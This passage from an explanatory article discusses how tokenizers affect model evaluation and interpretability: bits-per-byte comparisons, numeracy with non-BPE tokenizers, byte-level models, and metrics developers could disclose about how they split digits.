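where *B* is the number of bytes in the text and the sum runs over its tokens, each with the probability *p*(*t*) that the model gave it. Suppose two models each need 80 bits to predict a 100-byte sentence, but one splits it into 20 tokens and the other into 27. The first needs 4 bits per token and the second only about 3, which makes the second look better. Both need 0.8 bits per byte, which shows that they predict the sentence equally well.

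Comparing the probabilities of particular words is harder. *TokEval* cites a 2025 experiment by Lesci and colleagues, which found that a model can assign a string up to 17 times the probability when it is one token instead of two. If an audit tracks how strongly successive versions of a model prefer "comply" to "refuse", and a new version's tokenizer splits only one of these words, the measured preference could change for that reason alone.

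### Could developers choose tokenizers that are easier to study?

Multi-digit tokens make short sums easier to patch, while single-digit tokens make the steps of the answer visible, so neither is best for every experiment. A developer also has to consider accuracy and the extra compute that longer sequences need, and these will probably matter more than interpretability.

More radical alternatives have not yet solved the problem of accuracy. *Are Non-BPE Tokenizers Ready to Improve LLM Numeracy?*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, compares ordinary BPE with three of them:

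- transferring what a model has learned to a new tokenizer that splits digits in a controlled way;
- giving numbers a special token and encoding their values separately;
- working directly on bytes, the basic units in which computers store text.

None of the three alternatives beat BPE on arithmetic and ordinary language taken together. An alternative could still have been better at arithmetic but worse at language. The result also doesn't show which way of splitting digits within BPE is better.

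The second alternative resembles BitTokens, which did very well at multiplication in small models trained on arithmetic. Those experiments did not test whether a general language model can learn the encoding without losing other abilities, so the two results are compatible.

Byte-level models would remove some difficulties for interpretability. The word "aluminum" would always be eight bytes, so a researcher could find each letter at its own position. A new version of a model would also split text the same way as the old one, making their activations easier to compare. But 347 would still take three positions and 98 only two, so numbers of different lengths would still be hard to match. Almost every word would also span several bytes, and tasks that now have a one-token answer, such as completing a sentence with "Mary", would need several forward passes.

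Byte-level models also take more compute to run and to study with activation patching, because their sequences are longer. Some newer designs reduce the compute by grouping bytes into larger units inside the network, but a researcher would then have to check whether those units line up between two prompts. The arithmetic circuits researchers have found in language models all come from models with ordinary vocabularies, so there is no comparable evidence yet on whether byte-level models are easier to explain.

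Researchers now have suitable models for testing directly how the tokenizer affects mechanisms. *TokEval* mentions TokSuite, a set of fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizers. Meister released models with 1.27 billion parameters, trained with 46 different tokenizers. Two of these tokenizers have the same splitting rules, except that one groups digits from the left and the other from the right. The models trained with them share an architecture and training data, so a difference in how they handle carries would be much easier to attribute to the tokenizer than a difference between Llama and Gemma. The models may be too small to add long numbers reliably, and a researcher would then have to train them further on arithmetic first.

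### What a developer could disclose

A developer that doesn't want to publish its tokenizer could still publish measurements of how it splits numbers. *TokEval* proposes two that would be useful here. Digit boundary *F*₁ compares the tokenizer's cuts with those between groups of three counted from the right. If *P* is the share of the tokenizer's cuts that are in the right place and *R* is the share of the right places that it cuts, then

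*F*₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Digit split variability measures how consistently the tokenizer splits numbers of the same length. If *q*ᵢ is the share of numbers with the *i*th splitting pattern, it is

*H* = −Σ *q*ᵢ log₂ *q*ᵢ,

so it is 0 when every number of that length follows the same pattern. For the numbers 2249, 2250 and 2251, the four schemes score as follows:

| Scheme | Splits | *F*₁ | *H* (bits) |
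|---|---|---|---|
| Merges alone (GPT-2) | 2·249, 22·50, 225·1 | 0.33 | 1.58 |
| Threes from the left | 224·9, 225·0, 225·1 | 0 | 0 |
| Threes from the right | 2·249, 2·250, 2·251 | 1 | 0 |
| Digit by digit | 2·2·4·9, 2·2·5·0, 2·2·5·1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The two numbers distinguish all four schemes here, but the developer would have to report them separately for each digit count. With six-digit numbers, grouping from the left and grouping from the right produce the same boundaries, so both score 1. A high *F*₁ also doesn't mean a model is easy to study. Digit-by-digit splitting scores only 0.5 because it makes extra cuts, even though it treats every place value consistently.

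A third measure, operator isolation, is the share of symbols such as plus signs that the tokenizer keeps separate from neighbouring text. This matters for patching because the plus sign in a token such as "+3" has no position of its own.

The measures describe a tokenizer better than they predict a model's ability. In Meister's experiments, a higher *F*₁ correlated with better prediction of computer code, but the main correlations did not include an arithmetic benchmark. A higher *F*₁ also correlated with lower scores on a grammar test, apparently because tokenizers built with one algorithm happened to have a low *F*₁ and the models using them did well at grammar.

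A list of examples would be more useful to an auditor than a score. It could show how the tokenizer splits numbers of one to ten digits, common date formats, and words such as "yes", "no" and "refuse", with and without a space before them. Anthropic could settle how Claude groups digits by publishing the tokens for 1234567. An auditor testing how a model responds to particular names or instructions would also need a tool that splits any text, since no list could cover every prompt.
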